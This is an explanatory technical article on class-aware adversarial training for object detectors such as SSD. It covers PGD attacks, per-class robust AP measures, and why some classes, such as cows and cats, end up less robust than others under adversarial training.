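# Class-aware adversarial training and uneven robustness across classes in object detectors

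## Object detectors, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each one and names its category. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and medical imaging software use them. Like other neural networks, detectors are vulnerable to attackers who change the pixels of an image very slightly. These changes can make a detector miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that are not there. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and train it to give the right answer despite the attacks.

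Adversarial training protects classes unevenly. A detector trained this way can remain fairly accurate on cars, for instance, but be nearly useless on cows. Class-aware adversarial training is meant to spread the protection more evenly, chiefly by stopping the classes with the most objects in an image from dominating the attack used in training. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) introduced one such method in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*. It gives every class in an image the same total weight.

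### How a single-shot detector works

For each object it reports, a detector outputs a box (four numbers, for the position of the centre, the width and the height), a class and a confidence score. Much of the work on robust detection uses the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), which Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015, *SSD*) designed for speed. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026, *LipSSD*) still chose this old model for their robustness experiments, partly because so many earlier studies had used it.

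SSD starts from a fixed set of default boxes of various sizes and shapes. The standard version uses 8,732 of them to cover an image of 300 by 300 pixels. For each box, the network computes a score for every class, a score for "background", and four offsets that shift and stretch the box to fit an object it overlaps. Many default boxes overlap the same object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident of several heavily overlapping boxes of one class and discards the rest.

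Training SSD requires matching default boxes to real objects. Matches are based on overlap, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that share no area. SSD first matches each real object to the default box that overlaps it most, then adds every other default box whose overlap with a real object exceeds 0.5. One object can therefore have several matched default boxes. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a cat has two and a dog has one.

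The detector's loss, the number that training pushes down, adds up the errors on these matched boxes. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_{\text{cls}}^{(i)} + \ell_{\text{reg}}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of matched default boxes in the image. The classification loss $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The box-regression loss $\ell_{\text{reg}}$ measures how far the four predicted offsets are from the right ones. For an offset error $z$ it charges $0.5z^2$ if $z$ is smaller than 1 in size and $|z| - 0.5$ if it is larger. The formula leaves out one ingredient. SSD also trains on unmatched boxes, which should score as background, but only on those with the highest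 loss and on at most three for every matched box.

Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into an average, so a crowded image does not count for more than a sparse one, but it does not balance the classes within an image. With two matched boxes on the cat and one on the dog, two thirds of the terms come from the cat. In a street scene with nine matched boxes on cars and one on a dog, a tenth of the terms come from the dog.

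### Average precision and the two datasets

Researchers score a detector one class at a time. Suppose the test images contain four dogs and the detector reports five. A report is correct if its box overlaps a real dog by more than 0.5, but a second report of the same dog is wrong. Ranked from most to least confident, the five reports are correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong. Precision is the share of reports so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four dogs found so far. After two reports, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four, both are 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth dog, so precision counts as zero for recall above 0.75.

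Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. (The 2007 rules of the VOC benchmark sampled the curve at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall instead, which gives 0.68.) Papers often multiply AP by 100, so 0.69 becomes 69. mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. But a detector with an AP of 40 on each of two classes has the same mAP as one with 75 on one class and 5 on the other.

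Detection accuracy varies widely across classes even without an attack. The SSD of Liu and colleagues reached an mAP of 74.3 on clean test images, with an average precision of 86.1 for cats and 47.6 for bottles.

That result comes from PASCAL VOC, the smaller of the two datasets that most of this research uses. VOC has 20 classes, including people, animals such as cows and sheep, vehicles, and household objects such as chairs and potted plants. Researchers usually train on the combined 2007 and 2012 training images, which total 16,551 images with 40,058 objects, and test on 4,952 images from 2007. COCO is larger and harder. The 2017 version that Chen and colleagues used has 80 classes, 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images, which are used for testing. Their ordinarily trained SSD scored 75.2 on VOC and 45.1 on COCO.

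COCO and VOC also differ in how many classes appear in each image. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that a COCO image contains 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects on average, compared with fewer than 2 categories and 3 objects for VOC. Only one category appears in 10 percent of COCO images and more than 60 percent of VOC images. This difference matters for methods that balance classes within an image, because they have nothing to balance when the image contains a single category.

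### Perturbations, PGD and the two task attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, chosen to make the model fail on $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most the attacker may change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Most of the experiments on VOC and COCO use $\epsilon = 8$, about 3 percent of the range. An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it changes the label, but an attack on a detector can succeed in several ways. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks by whether they make objects vanish, change their labels, fabricate objects or only shift the boxes.

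To find a damaging perturbation, the attacker turns the training procedure around. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on a fixed image. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

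$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ brings any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit, and the attacker repeats the process from the new image. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

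The step size makes a surprisingly large difference. If a pixel has a value of 100 in the clean image and the budget is 8, an attack starting from that image can reach nine values between 92 and 108 with steps of 2, but only 92, 100 and 108 with steps of 8. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) compared four step sizes on detectors. They found that a quarter of the budget was the most damaging and used it for 20 steps per image.

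All of this assumes a white-box attacker, one who has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A detector has more than one loss, so the attacker must also choose which to raise. The attack A_cls applies PGD to the classification loss alone, and A_reg applies it to the box-regression loss alone. Either is enough to ruin an undefended detector. Li and colleagues found that, with a budget of 8, an ordinary SSD's mAP on VOC fell from 76.2 on clean images to 1.3 under A_cls and 5.3 under A_reg. The mAP of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, fell from 80.4 to 0.1 under A_cls and 0.2 under A_reg.

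In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang found that a one-step attack on either the classification loss or the box regression loss lowered both the accuracy of the class labels and the overlap of the boxes. They give two reasons. Both outputs depend on the same underlying network, so a perturbation that corrupts its features harms both, and non-maximum suppression uses scores and boxes together. The effect on classification may explain why an attack on the boxes alone does so much harm even to AP at an overlap of 0.5, which tolerates imprecise boxes. However, the gradients of the two losses differ in size and often point in different directions, so the change to a pixel that most hurts classification may help box regression.

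### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The condition under the max limits the change in any pixel value to at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a training image $x$ with correct answer $y$. The outer minimisation is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep this worst-case loss low, on average over the training data. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD or an attack that needs less computation against the current model, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images as in ordinary training.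 It then runs the attack on the next batch against the updated model.

In the inner step, PGD searches for the worst perturbation but may not find it. If it did, a low training loss would mean that no attack within the budget could do much damage to the training images. Mądry and colleagues tested this search by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that better gradient-based attacks are hard to find. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images, though, and a detector's loss has many more parts.

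Plain adversarial training, the most direct version for a detector, puts the total loss $L$ of SSD into the formula and changes nothing else. In the experiments of Li and colleagues on VOC, it raised the mAP of SSD from 1.3 to 20.7 under A_cls and from 5.3 to 37.7 under A_reg, but lowered it on clean images from 76.2 to 54.8. The defended detector still loses more than half of its clean-image mAP under A_cls, which targets the class labels.

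The inner loss need not be the total loss, and most later methods differ mainly in which inner loss they use. The starting point is MTD, which Zhang and Wang proposed in 2019. They reasoned that the classification and box-regression gradients partly cancel, so a perturbation computed from the total loss is a compromise between them. MTD therefore makes two perturbed copies of each training image, one with a single step up the classification loss and one with a single step up the box-regression loss, and trains on the copy with the higher total loss. With a budget of 8 on VOC, their MTD detector scored 29.1 under the classification attack and 31.9 under the box attack, against 18.3 and 27.2 for a detector they trained on perturbations computed from the total loss. It also scored higher on clean images, at 48.0 against 38.7. However, when Li and colleagues trained both kinds of detector themselves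 and attacked them with smaller steps, MTD showed no significant improvement over plain adversarial training.

The broader idea that the choice of training attack affects how well the defence works has more support. Winter and colleagues found that training on a mix of strong attacks with different objectives produced more robust detectors than training on any single attack. Lébé and colleagues warn that robustness to one attack may not carry over to others. They built an SSD whose layers limit how much a small change in the input can alter the output. With the same adversarial training, it scored up to 15 mAP points higher than a standard SSD on attacks not used in training.

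MTD weighs one task against the other but ignores classes. If nine of the ten matched boxes in an image contain cars and the tenth contains a dog, both candidate perturbations come mostly from the cars. Zhang and Wang reported their results as mAP, which does not show whether training made the detector more robust for the dog. Their examples of remaining failures include small objects and objects that resemble another class, and both problems affect some classes more than others.

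Class-wise adversarial training can raise a detector's average robustness and still leave a class almost undefended. Chen and colleagues attacked their detectors on VOC with a class-wise attack, which runs PGD on a loss that weights the classes in each image equally. The attack reduced an ordinary SSD to an mAP of 0.6. Class-wise adversarial training, which is meant to protect all classes evenly, raised that to 19.9, but the AP was 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows. This result leaves open whether any reweighting of classes can close gaps of that size or only raise the average.

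## How per-class robustness is measured

The scores of 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows are robust APs. A class's robust AP is its average precision on test images that an attacker has perturbed, using a stated attack $a$ and a stated budget $\epsilon$:

$$R_c(a,\epsilon)=\int_0^1 p_c(r)\,dr$$

Here $p_c(r)$ is the precision for class $c$ at recall $r$ on the perturbed images. The calculation is otherwise the same as for clean AP.

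A perturbation can cover the whole image, so the robust AP of one class depends partly on the others. If an attack makes the detector label a cow as a dog, the missed cow lowers the AP for cows, and the false detection may also lower the AP for dogs.

### Measures of unevenness

A detector has one robust AP per class, which makes 20 on VOC and 80 on COCO, and there are several ways to summarize them. In the table below, $A_c$ is the clean AP of class $c$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the robust APs, which is the mAP under attack.

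| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class AP | $\min_c R_c$ | How well does the detector do on its weakest class? |
| Best-to-worst gap | $\max_c R_c-\min_c R_c$ | How far apart are the two extremes? |
| Spread | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_c (R_c-\bar{R})^2}$ | How far is a typical class from the mean? |
| Retained share | $R_c/A_c$ | How much of its clean AP does a class keep? |

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two detectors, A and B, each recognise three classes. The table gives their AP before and after the same attack.

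| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 80 → 50 | 80 → 42 |
| Dog | 60 → 30 | 80 → 42 |
| Cow | 40 → 10 | 20 → 6 |
| mAP | 60 → 30 | 60 → 30 |
| Worst-class AP | 10 | 6 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 40 | 36 |
| Spread | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Lowest retained share | 25% | 30% |

Detector A has the higher worst-class score and the smaller spread, but B has the smaller gap and the higher minimum retained share. The gap leaves out the dog score. The spread uses the squared distances of all three classes from the mean, so B's cow score, 24 points below the mean, greatly increases its spread. If missing a cow is the most harmful mistake, A is the better choice, even though its gap is larger.

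A small gap or spread can also mean that a detector is equally bad on every class. Under the class-wise attack, the undefended SSD of Chen and colleagues scores almost zero on nearly every class, so its spread is only 2.0 points, compared with 10.8 after class-wise adversarial training. To account for this, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) divides the standard deviation by the mean. On this normalised measure, the undefended SSD scores above 3 and the trained one 0.54, which makes the trained detector the more even of the two.

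Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, use another measure from economics, the Gini coefficient, which adds up the differences in robustness between all pairs of classes and scales the total by the mean. They compared 22 image classifiers and found that the more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. The gap also grows when the best class gains more than the worst, so a growing gap does not show that any class has lost protection. Worst-class AP should therefore accompany any figure for the gap or spread.

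### Equal robustness and equal loss

Equal robust AP and equal loss of AP are different goals, because a class that was weak before the attack can lose the same amount of AP as other classes and still have lower robust AP. Detector A loses exactly 30 points on every class, but its robust AP is still very uneven because the classes had different AP before the attack. In detector B, cows lose only 14 points, the least of any class, and still have the lowest robust AP.

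For image classifiers, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, made the distinction exact. Their goal of "equalized robustness" requires roughly the same error rate under attack for every class. They split that error rate into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}_c=\text{standard error}_c+\text{boundary error}_c$$

The standard error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right until the attacker perturbs them. The robust error is the sum of the two. If boundary errors are equal across classes, the attack adds the same share of errors to every class. For robust errors to be equal, classes that are harder to recognise on clean images must have smaller boundary errors.

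The choice of goal changes which training method looks better. Xu and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One method had a slightly lower worst-class boundary error than another (53.7 versus 54.2 percent) but a higher worst-class robust error (80.1 versus 73.3 percent).

AP does not split as neatly, because it depends on how the detector ranks its detections as well as on how many are wrong. The drop in AP, $A_c-R_c$, still plays much the same role as the boundary error. It helps show what an attack did to a class, but robust AP is the better test of whether the class has enough protection, because people who rely on a detector need it to find the objects in that class.

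Loss of accuracy can also be reported in points or as a proportion of the clean score, which is the score on uncorrupted images. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) measured the share of the clean score that whole detectors, not individual classes, kept on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow and blur. Two versions of Faster R-CNN, with clean scores of 36.3 and 41.3 on COCO, both lost about 18 points, so the weaker one kept 50 percent of its clean score and the stronger one 57 percent.

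A detector may retain a high share of its clean score under attack because that score was low to begin with. On VOC, the mAP of one of Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors fell from 34.3 to 20.4 under A_cls, retaining 59 percent. Their class-wise trained detector fell from 51.3 to 22.4, retaining 44 percent, although it was more accurate both with and without the attack. Michaelis and colleagues ask researchers to report the clean score, the corrupted score and the ratio together, which lets readers see when a high ratio comes with a low clean score.

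### What mAP hides

Detectors A and B have the same mAP before and after the attack, even though the attack affects their classes differently. A failure in one class is easier to miss when there are more classes. On COCO, if one class's AP drops from 40 to zero, mAP falls by only half a point. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) warns that an average is particularly dangerous if the vulnerable class is important, such as humans.

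With hundreds of classes, a full list of APs is hard to read, and averages over groups of classes are a useful compromise. The best-known grouping comes from LVIS, a dataset with over 1,000 categories that Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, built to study detection when many categories have few examples. It sorts categories by the number of training images that contain them:

| Group | Training images | Categories in LVIS v1.0 |
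|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1–10 | 337 |
| Common | 11–100 | 461 |
| Frequent | More than 100 | 405 |

Researchers report the mean AP of each group alongside the overall figure. *Equalization Loss v2* (Tan, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used an ordinarily trained model as a baseline. That model had an overall AP of 16.1 for object outlines, with 27.4 on frequent categories, 12.0 on common ones and 0.0 on rare ones.

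A study of COCO would need different cut-offs, because probably every class would count as frequent under these. Even toasters, which are among the rarest objects in COCO, appear in about 0.2 percent of images, or more than 200 training images. The groups also capture imbalance only across the whole dataset. A class may appear in thousands of training images and still be outnumbered by cars in most of them.

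### Why every figure needs a named attack

A detector's robust AP depends on the attack used to measure it. With the same budget of 8, Chen and colleagues' undefended SSD had an mAP of 16.2 when the attack took one step to increase the classification loss, and 1.2 when it took ten. The AP for individual classes also varies with the attack. The class-wise trained detector had an AP for cows of 8.9 under an attack modelled on MTD, and 3.3 under the class-wise attack.

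The attack's objective matters as much as its strength when researchers measure how unevenly robust a detector is across classes. If an attack mainly targets the cars in a street scene, the robust AP for dogs may be high only because the attack barely targeted them, and a different attack could lower it. To compare the robustness of two classes, researchers need an attack that targets both strongly.

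The overlap threshold should also be reported with the figure. Chen and colleagues score COCO at an overlap of 0.5, whereas COCO's standard AP averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers. The names of the metrics vary too. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "AP" for the average over classes at one threshold and "mAP" for the average over several thresholds. It adds that published results are hard to compare because studies also differ in their detectors, datasets and limits on the attacker.

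### Noise in per-class AP

Training the same detector twice gives different APs, and the differences are larger for single classes than for the average. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) trained a small detector five times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of mAP was 0.7 points, but for the class with the fewest test objects (117), the highest and lowest APs differed by 15.5 percent in relative terms. Even three runs can be too few to estimate the variation, since the standard deviation of AP for medium-sized objects was 0.3 points over the first three runs and 2.5 over all five.

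Per-class AP is also noisy when a class has few test examples. According to *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the AP of a class with five or fewer test examples has a standard error above 10 points, and a single change in the ranking can move it by more than 20 points.

Noise especially distorts worst-class AP and the gap, because both depend on extreme values. If 20 classes had the same true robust AP, and each was measured with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured gap would average about 7.5 points instead of zero. Classes with few test objects have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to rank last by chance.

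Averaging over several classes or runs is a partial remedy. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reports the average of the worst 10 percent of classes when a dataset has only 50 or 100 test images per class. On COCO, that would be the worst eight classes. *MosaicFusion* (2023) averages five independent runs, the usual practice in the LVIS challenge. A single run can reveal a 40-point gap between cars and cows, but it is weak evidence that a new training method has improved the score for cows by two points.

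### Class frequency and test-set size

AP also depends on how common a class is in the test images. Suppose the images contain 1,000 cars and 100 cows, and a detector finds half of each while making 100 false reports of each. Its precision is 500/600, or 0.83, for cars but 50/150, or 0.33, for cows, because the false reports make up a larger share of the detections for the rarer class.

The retained share does not remove this effect. If an attack halves the number of cars and cows the detector finds and leaves the false reports unchanged, precision falls to 0.71 for cars and 0.20 for cows. These values are 86 percent of the original precision for cars and 60 percent for cows, although the attack hid the same proportion of each.

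*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a correction called normalised precision, which pretends that every class has the same number of test objects, $N$:

$$p_N=\frac{rN}{rN+f}$$

Here $r$ is recall and $f$ is the number of false reports. With $N$ set to 550, the average of the two classes, both classes have a precision of 0.73 before the attack and 0.58 after it. The correction is less important when comparing two detectors on the same class and images, because the number of objects is the same for both. It matters for the gap and the spread, which compare classes.

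Test set size also biases the measurement. Gupta and colleagues found that AP tends to be higher on smaller test sets, especially for rare classes. The same model scored 24.8 AP on random sets of 5,000 LVIS images and 18.4 on the full 20,000. The toaster class in COCO showed a similar effect. Researchers sometimes attack only a subset of the test images. If they then divide AP under attack by clean AP on the full set, they will tend to overstate the share of AP that the detector retains.

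### The limit on detections per image

AP is supposed to treat each class separately, but evaluation software usually keeps only a fixed number of detections per image across all classes. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) shows how this limit makes classes compete. In its example, the limit is two, and a detector is certain of two objects of one class and 80 percent sure of one object of another. If the detector keeps its two most confident detections, the APs are 1.0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. If it discards one of the certain detections to keep the less certain one, the expected APs are 0.5 and 0.8, and the mean rises to 0.65.

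On LVIS, raising the limit from 300 to 10,000 detections per image increased AP from 12.6 to 19.8 for rare classes, but only from 28.6 to 30.1 for frequent ones. Much of the apparent weakness of rare classes therefore came from the per-image limit. Dave and colleagues recommend replacing it with a limit of 10,000 detections per class over the whole test set.

Raising the limit above 100 detections per image barely changed COCO's score on clean images, from 37.4 to 37.5, presumably because COCO has so few classes. But an attack that creates hundreds of confident false detections could reach the limit even on COCO and push out correct detections of other classes.

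## Why some classes end up less robust than others

The 40-point gap between cars and cows in Chen and colleagues' detector could have several causes. Cars may outnumber another class within an image or across the whole dataset, and VOC has almost four times as many training objects for cars as for cows. Cows may also be hard to recognise however many of them the training images contain. The word "imbalance" can refer to all three problems, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

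### Three causes

Within-image imbalance means that one class has many more matched default boxes than another in the same image. It can occur even when two classes are equally recognisable and have the same number of boxes across the training set. For example, a training set might contain 100 street scenes, each with nine cars and one dog, and 800 photographs of a single dog. If every object has one matched box, each class has 900 boxes. In the street scenes, though, cars contribute nine tenths of the loss that the attacker maximises, so the training attack on those 100 dogs may be weak. The remedy is to give each class in an image the same total weight. This imbalance produces a gap in robustness only if the same class is usually outnumbered. If half of the street scenes had nine dogs and one car instead, and there were no other photographs, both classes would be affected equally.

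Dataset-level imbalance means that one class has many more training objects than another in the whole dataset. It can occur without imbalance within images, for example when 9,000 images show one car each and 1,000 show one dog each. Weighting classes equally within each image would change nothing here, because no image contains two classes. Developers would have to give dogs more weight across the dataset or show the detector the dog images more often.

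Class difficulty covers the other reasons a class is hard to recognise, such as a close resemblance to another class. It is the only factor when every image contains one object and every class has the same number of images. Weights based on class counts would then be equal and have no effect. A remedy has to adjust training according to how badly the model does on each class, for instance by giving weak classes more weight or a stronger attack.

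### Object counts in VOC and COCO

*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) lists the number of objects and images for each class in the 2007 data. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) does the same for the 2012 data. The usual VOC training set combines the two datasets. The counts exclude objects that the annotators marked as difficult to recognise.

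| Class | Training objects | Images with the class | Objects per such image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13,256 | 6,095 | 2.2 |
| Car | 3,267 | 1,874 | 1.7 |
| Chair | 3,152 | 1,564 | 2.0 |
| Dog | 2,025 | 1,707 | 1.2 |
| Bottle | 1,764 | 950 | 1.9 |
| Bird | 1,605 | 1,095 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 1,593 | 1,417 | 1.1 |
| Potted plant | 1,487 | 772 | 1.9 |
| Aeroplane | 1,171 | 908 | 1.3 |
| Boat | 1,140 | 689 | 1.7 |
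| TV or monitor | 1,108 | 831 | 1.3 |
| Horse | 1,072 | 769 | 1.4 |
| Sheep | 1,070 | 421 | 2.5 |
| Bicycle | 1,064 | 795 | 1.3 |
| Motorbike | 1,052 | 771 | 1.4 |
| Train | 925 | 805 | 1.1 |
| Cow | 847 | 444 | 1.9 |
| Dining table | 824 | 738 | 1.1 |
| Bus | 822 | 607 | 1.4 |
| Sofa | 814 | 736 | 1.1 |

People make up 33 percent of the 40,058 objects in VOC, about nine times the average for the other classes. Without them, the dataset is only mildly imbalanced, with four cars for every sofa.

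COCO is more imbalanced than VOC. *Microsoft COCO* reports nearly 270,000 people among the 886,000 objects in the 2014 training and validation images, which the 2017 version divides differently. People make up about 30 percent of the objects, a similar share to VOC's, but they outnumber the average for the other 79 classes, 7,800 objects, by about 35 to 1. Most COCO classes are still large. *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges* (2021) notes that 82 of the 91 categories originally planned for COCO have more than 5,000 labelled objects.

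The two datasets differ more in how often classes appear together in an image. VOC's 16,551 training images contain an average of 1.45 classes each (the total of the image column divided by the number of images), less than half of COCO's 3.5. Chen and colleagues plotted the number of objects and classes per image for both datasets and expected their method to be less effective on VOC because fewer classes appear together in its images.

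Object counts alone do not explain why cows have such a low AP, so something about the classes themselves must also matter. Buses have slightly fewer training objects than cows, yet under the class-wise attack the same detector had an AP of 26.6 for buses and 3.3 for cows. Chairs are the third most common class, but their AP was just 10.9. Cows also do not seem especially likely to be outnumbered within an image, since images with cows contain 1.9 cows on average, while images with buses contain only 1.4 buses.

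### Gaps between equally common classes

The clearest evidence for class difficulty comes from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Each image shows one main object and the ten classes have equal numbers of images, so neither kind of imbalance can explain a gap between classes. Xu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, then measured each version's error rate. The attack was PGD with a budget of 8.

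| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 for cats. It also raised the error on clean images more for cats, which widened the gap between the two classes from 9.5 to 28.7 points. But the clean error roughly tripled for both classes, so part of the wider gap could come from the classifier making more mistakes overall.

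Other experiments also found that cats were a weak class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that accuracy for cats was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training. Under attack, it was more than 30 points below an average of 48.8 percent. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* that accuracy under PGD was 71.6 percent for cars and 25.3 percent for cats. They tested four forms of adversarial training against five attacks, and cars were always the most robust class and cats the least.

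This consistency suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in the images, not in a particular network. Benz and colleagues compared several network designs by their patterns of above-average and below-average classes. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern, every pair of designs scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made even less difference. But replacing the adversarial attack with natural corruptions such as frost or pixelation usually made dogs the weakest class instead of cats.

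Tian and colleagues also compared the gap between the best and worst classes across six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 10.8 points for ordinary classifiers on clean images and 52.8 points for adversarially trained classifiers under attack. It rose from 5.5 to 37.1 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but only from 68 to 78 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Both the training method and the test images differ in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from training. Stronger attacks widen the gap by themselves. Replacing the one-step FGSM attack with PGD lowered one classifier's accuracy by 16 points on cats but only 10 on cars.

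Similarity between classes appears to explain much of why some are less robust. Under attack, classifiers confuse cats with dogs far more often than animals with vehicles. To test whether the similar class was responsible, Tian and colleagues took 200 cat images that an attack had caused a classifier to label as dogs, removed all dogs from the training data and retrained the classifier. It then resisted the attack on 119 of the 200 images. The attack still succeeded on the other 81, because an attacker can often find another wrong label once the similar class is gone.

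### Why robust training can widen the gap

Xu and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to test whether the gap was only a by-product of lower average accuracy. The model has two equally common classes, and each image is a list of $d$ numbers. In the easy class, these numbers are normally distributed around $-\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the hard class, they are normally distributed around $+\eta$ with the larger standard deviation $K\sigma$, so the images vary more.

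The best linear classifier adds up the numbers and predicts the hard class if the total exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$t(\eta)=K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2d\sigma^2\ln K}{K^2-1}}-\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta$$

The two classes are equally dense at this threshold, so a small move in either direction would add as many errors in one class as it removed in the other. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ shifts every number by $\epsilon$ towards the other class, which moves the centres to $\pm(\eta-\epsilon)$ and leaves the spreads unchanged. The threshold that minimises errors under attack is therefore $t(\eta-\epsilon)$. The threshold rises as the centres get closer, so robust training moves the boundary towards the hard class.

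An example in which each image is a single number shows the effect. The class centres are −2 and +2, and the standard deviation is 1 for the easy class and 2 for the hard class. The table gives the error rate (%) for three training budgets, first on clean images and then under an attack with a budget of 1.

| Training budget | Threshold | Hard, clean | Easy, clean | Hard, attacked | Easy, attacked |
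|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 35.2 | 10.8 |

Without an attack, the best threshold is on the easy class's side of zero because the hard class's examples are widely scattered. An attack pushes the classes together, which puts many of the tightly packed easy examples near the threshold. Moving the threshold toward the hard class then prevents more errors among the easy examples than it causes among the hard ones.

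Robust training raises the average clean error only from 8.5 to 10.1 percent, but it widens the gap between the classes from 7 to 18 points, so lower overall accuracy does not fully explain the wider gap. It also lowers the average error under attack from 25.3 to 23.0 percent while making the hard class more vulnerable. Minimising the average error can require a higher error on one class, even when both classes count equally.

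In this model, training can only move the threshold, so one class can improve only if the other gets worse. A real neural network can also learn to rely on features that are harder to disturb. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did make cats more robust, though much less so than cars. The model gives a reason for the gap to widen, but it cannot predict its size in a real network.

According to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), Ma and colleagues found in experiments that training with a larger budget makes robustness vary more between classes. The two-class model behaves the same way, and the finding suggests that developers may have to choose between higher average robustness and more even robustness. *DAFA* (2024) considers the distance between classes as well as the variety within them. It argues that a hard class benefits more from moving its boundary with close neighbours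 than from moving its boundary with distant classes. For cats, that would mean concentrating on the boundary with dogs rather than trucks.

### What detectors add

Detectors face all of these problems and several that CIFAR-10 classifiers do not, including object size. *Microsoft COCO* notes that smaller objects are generally harder to recognise and require more use of the surrounding scene. A class that usually appears small, such as bottles, may therefore be difficult even if it looks unlike any other class.

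An object's size also affects how many default boxes it matches. If an object has less than half the area of SSD's smallest default box, its overlap with any default box cannot exceed 0.5, so it gets only the single match that SSD guarantees. A larger object may match several. If an image contains a bus with six matched boxes and three bottles with one each, the bus contributes two thirds of the matched-box terms in the loss. The object counts for VOC and COCO are therefore only a rough guide to which class dominates an attack.

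Detectors must also tell objects from background, so an attacker can make a detector miss a cow by lowering its score enough, without making it look like a horse. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (2019), a review, treats the excess of background boxes as a separate problem from imbalance among object classes. Most candidate boxes contain no object, however many objects each class has, so balancing the classes would not remove this excess.

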